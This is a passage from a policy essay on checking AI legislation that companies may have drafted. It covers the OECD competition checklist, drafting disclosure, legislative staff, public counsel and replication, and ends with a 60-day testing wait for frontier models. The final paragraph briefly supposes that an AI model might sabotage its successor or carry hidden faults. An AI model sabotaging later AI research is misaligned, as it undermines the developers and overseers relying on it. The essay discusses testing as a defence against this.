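The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes a competition checklist for officials who draft laws. Officials ask whether a rule would limit the number or range of suppliers, limit their ability to compete, reduce their incentive to compete, or limit customers' choices and information. If it would do any of these, they look for a less restrictive way to reach the same goal. The checklist's detailed items fit AI proposals well. For example, one covers rules that raise costs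 for some suppliers, especially newcomers, relative to others, and another covers exemptions from competition law.

When the OECD applied the checklist to four sectors of the Greek economy in 2013, it found 555 potentially harmful restrictions and recommended changes to 329. One of them limited the shelf life of milk sold as fresh to five days, which protected Greek dairies from distant competitors. The OECD estimated that all the changes would bring benefits of about €5.2 billion a year. Because that figure is the OECD's own forecast, the review is better evidence that the checklist finds restrictions than that removing them has economic benefits. An official deciding on an AI rule must also judge how dangerous a model is, and the checklist can't be used for that.

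Publishing who drafted each clause would make question 3 much easier to answer, because readers could compare the text with the drafter's existing practice. But disclosure doesn't stop a clause from passing. In May 2013 *The New York Times* reported that more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill on bank trading in derivatives reflected Citigroup's recommendations. The House passed the bill that October, and a version of the provision became law in December 2014 in a large spending act. Journalists can also recover some of the information without a disclosure rule. In 2019 *USA Today* and its partners used software to compare state bills with model texts written by interest groups, and found at least 10,000 near copies introduced over eight years, of which more than 2,100 had become law. That information would have been more useful at the time of the votes.

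Legislators would depend less on companies' drafts if they had their own technical staff. Khan argues that a government which merely ratifies companies' proposals is not making policy democratically. Khan also argues that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in 2014 that state legislators with fewer resources relied more on model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group in which companies and conservative legislators write legislation together. Those legislators might have favoured such bills anyway, but the finding is some evidence that staff reduce dependence.

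Until 1995, Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which cost roughly $20 million a year. In a 1984 paper for the office, the physicist Ashton Carter concluded that a near-perfect missile defence in space was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper. The office asked outside experts to review it and stood by it, which a contractor dependent on the Pentagon might not have dared to do. Congress still funded the missile programme for years, so having its own experts gave it better information but did not make it act on that information.

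A government can also pay someone to argue the other side. Florida has a Public Counsel, a state-funded lawyer who represents utility customers when electricity companies ask for higher rates. The economist Stephen Littlechild found that settlements involving the counsel accounted for roughly three-quarters of the rate reductions in the state between 1976 and 2002, worth nearly $4 billion. Regulators might have ordered some of those reductions anyway. An opponent of an AI company would have a harder job, because AI companies don't have to show unreleased models to an outside lawyer, whereas an electricity company has to open its accounts. Paying an opponent will probably achieve little unless they can see the evidence.

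Independent replication has the best record of these tools. In 2015 a large team repeated 100 psychology studies. Nearly all the originals had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats found one. Replication can also vindicate a disputed result. In the 1990s, the American government used a Harvard study linking fine soot to early deaths to justify stricter air standards, and industry groups attacked the study. The researchers gave their data to the Health Effects Institute, which the government and carmakers fund jointly. Its reanalysis, published in 2000, reached nearly the same result. Neither side could easily dismiss the work because both had helped pay for it, but it took about three years. For the waiting period, replication would mean estimating the delay with a forecasting model that the AI Futures Project did not build. Someone could do this before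 Congress votes.

### When the answers mislead

These questions are useful for finding clauses that benefit their author, but a suspicious legislator who deleted every such clause would sometimes make a mistake. In the waiting period, for example, comparing each model with the same company's previous model would preserve the leader's advantage, which counts against it under the second question. A legislator who wanted to deny Anthropic this benefit would choose the comparison with the whole industry.

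But the follower's model has its own training and possibly its own hidden faults, so testing Claude for 60 days shows very little about whether an OpenAI or Google model of similar ability would sabotage its successor. Under the industry-wide comparison, testers would have 15 days with the model of a follower 45 days behind, and no guaranteed time with the model of a follower 90 days behind. Under the version that favours the leader, they would have 60 days with each. If the purpose of the wait is to test models before they do research, the version that favours the leader is also the safer one, and that would be true even if Anthropic had drafted it only to stay ahead.
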